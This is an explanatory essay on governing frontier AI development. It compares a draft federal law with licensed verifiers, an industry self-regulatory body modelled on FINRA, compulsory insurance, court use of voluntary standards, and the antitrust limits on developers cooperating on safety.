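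The draft also defines acceptable risk. A developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the size and probability of both. No state law contains such a test.

This test is lenient, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring benefits worth $500 billion and carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. A further safeguard costing $1 billion might halve the risk, cutting the expected harm by $50 billion, but the model would pass without it. A stricter test would require the developer to take every precaution worth its cost. The estimates would also be hard to check, since a developer is likely to be optimistic about its own model's benefits.

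The licensed organisations would have reasons to be both strict and lenient. The Center would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models that organisation had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. But developers would choose and pay their own verifier, so an organisation known for being strict might lose clients. The draft would also protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Few organisations might accept the work without that protection, but the protection would also remove one reason to be careful.

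A developer would have to report how it responded to the verifier's recommendations. The draft's own penalties cover failures to hire a verifier, give it access, file reports and keep records, but they don't directly punish a developer for rejecting a recommendation. The Center could make some corrections compulsory through regulations. The maximum fine of $1 million a day for each violation is about half a percent of Anthropic's recent daily revenue. A fine of that size would not make a developer comply, but a court could also order it to.

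The draft defines a reportable incident more broadly than the states do. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any failure of its safeguards, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted.

In return, developers would gain a single set of rules, because states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate models after release. As drafted, the ban on state laws would begin immediately, but developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire a verifier. The ban and the new duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the audits might run for only about two years.

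### Rules written by the industry under supervision

The American securities industry offers another way to combine the two approaches. Stockbroking firms must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overrule its decisions. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for frontier AI, with the Frontier Model Forum as the private body and a new federal agency above it.

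FINRA works like a members-only standard, except that membership is compulsory. A similar body for AI would fix the main weakness of the Forum today, which is that a developer can gain an advantage by staying out. The members' own experts would help write the rules, so the agency would not have to match the industry's knowledge. Minor changes could take effect immediately, as they do at FINRA, where the Commission then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes take a few months, which is still much faster than legislation.

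Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The developer would then have to run further tests, and the body could block the release if the results were poor. Developers' fees would fund the body, so it could pay enough to attract technical staff.

Thomas accepts the risk that the industry might write rules to suit itself, but argues that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that independent directors, public comment and a strong agency would limit the risk. He also thinks established firms would gain little by raising costs for newcomers, since frontier models already cost billions of dollars.

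The opposite danger seems more serious. In Gan's model, even labs that act together ignore losses to people outside the industry, so they would choose rules that are too loose for the public. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with a board seat and great political influence. The public and the agency could watch so few companies more easily, but the companies could also agree more easily on what not to require. The body's value would therefore depend on whether the agency could impose a stricter rule against the members' wishes.

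### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could instead require developers to buy insurance against the harm their models cause. Insurers would charge developers with weak safeguards more, which would put a price on risk without requiring legislators to choose the precautions. Insurance would also make more money available to victims when a disaster cost more than the developer could pay.

Insurers will cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. According to Thomas, the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, half the property damage that makes an incident catastrophic under the state AI laws. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster and must insure itself for $1 billion. The fair premium is about $1 million a year, while the expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the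 developer $500,000 a year in premiums but reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year.

Insurers would also struggle to set the price because they have no record of AI catastrophes and the technology changes quickly. Thomas points to cyberattack insurers, who took decades to improve their customers' security and then did so mainly by requiring familiar measures such as prompt software updates. Compulsory insurance could likewise discourage the most careless practices, but a government would still need other rules for the largest risks.

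### Voluntary standards in court

Courts can give a voluntary standard legal force without a new statute by using it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. A victim could cite the standard even against a developer that never adopted it. This would address the main gap in an open-access standard, which is that firms can choose not to adopt it. Courts could also expect more of developers as the standard improved.

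Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability, however. In the *T.J. Hooper*, an American case decided in 1932, tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they lacked working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. AI developers that agreed on a weak standard could therefore still be held liable even if they followed it.

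The law on AI harms is still developing. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the break-in foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Developers could learn from cases like this which precautions courts expect.

Courts act after the harm, though, so their view of reasonable care can help prevent an irreversible catastrophe only if developers anticipate that view. Some proposals would instead reward careful firms in advance. Thomas describes California's SB 813, a bill that would let licensed organisations verify developers and give some protection from liability to those that pass. This would give firms a reason to volunteer, but the least careful could still decline, and a developer with legal protection would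 have less to fear from an accident.

### What competition law allows

Rivals that want to adopt a standard together also have to consider competition law. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts automatically condemn agreements such as price fixing, but weigh the benefits of most others against their harm to competition.

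Developers can probably share safety tests, report dangerous incidents to one another and help write technical standards. Agreeing to pause development is legally much riskier, because courts may see it as a limit on output, which cartels use to raise prices. Felstead thinks OpenAI could face legal trouble even for keeping its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI and to help it instead.

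Companies may avoid cooperation that courts would allow because they are unsure whether it is legal. In December 2024, American regulators withdrew guidelines that had described which collaborations between competitors were legally safe. A law that protects joint research does not cover agreements to restrict output. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, possibly because sharing unreleased ones might have attracted regulators' attention. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but a developer facing a sudden danger may not have time to wait for the review.

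An open-access standard avoids part of this problem. If an independent body writes it and each developer decides separately whether to follow it, the developers have made no agreement with one another. Because anyone may adopt it, established firms can't use it to shut out newcomers, as they might with a members-only standard. Developers could also slow down without negotiating, by responding to what their rivals visibly do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if they promised one another to adopt a standard that limited development, open access would not protect them.

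Competition law therefore most hinders the kind of agreement that would reduce risk most in Gan's model, a common limit on speed. The White House accord probably avoids this problem because it doesn't limit speed. A legal minimum would avoid it too, since each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals.

Felstead suggests that Congress could also permit developers to pause jointly when they discover a specific danger, with a time limit and a public review process. Companies could then act together before legislators had agreed on a rule. They could also misuse this permission to delay a competitor or protect their profits, so someone outside the industry would have to check that the danger was real.
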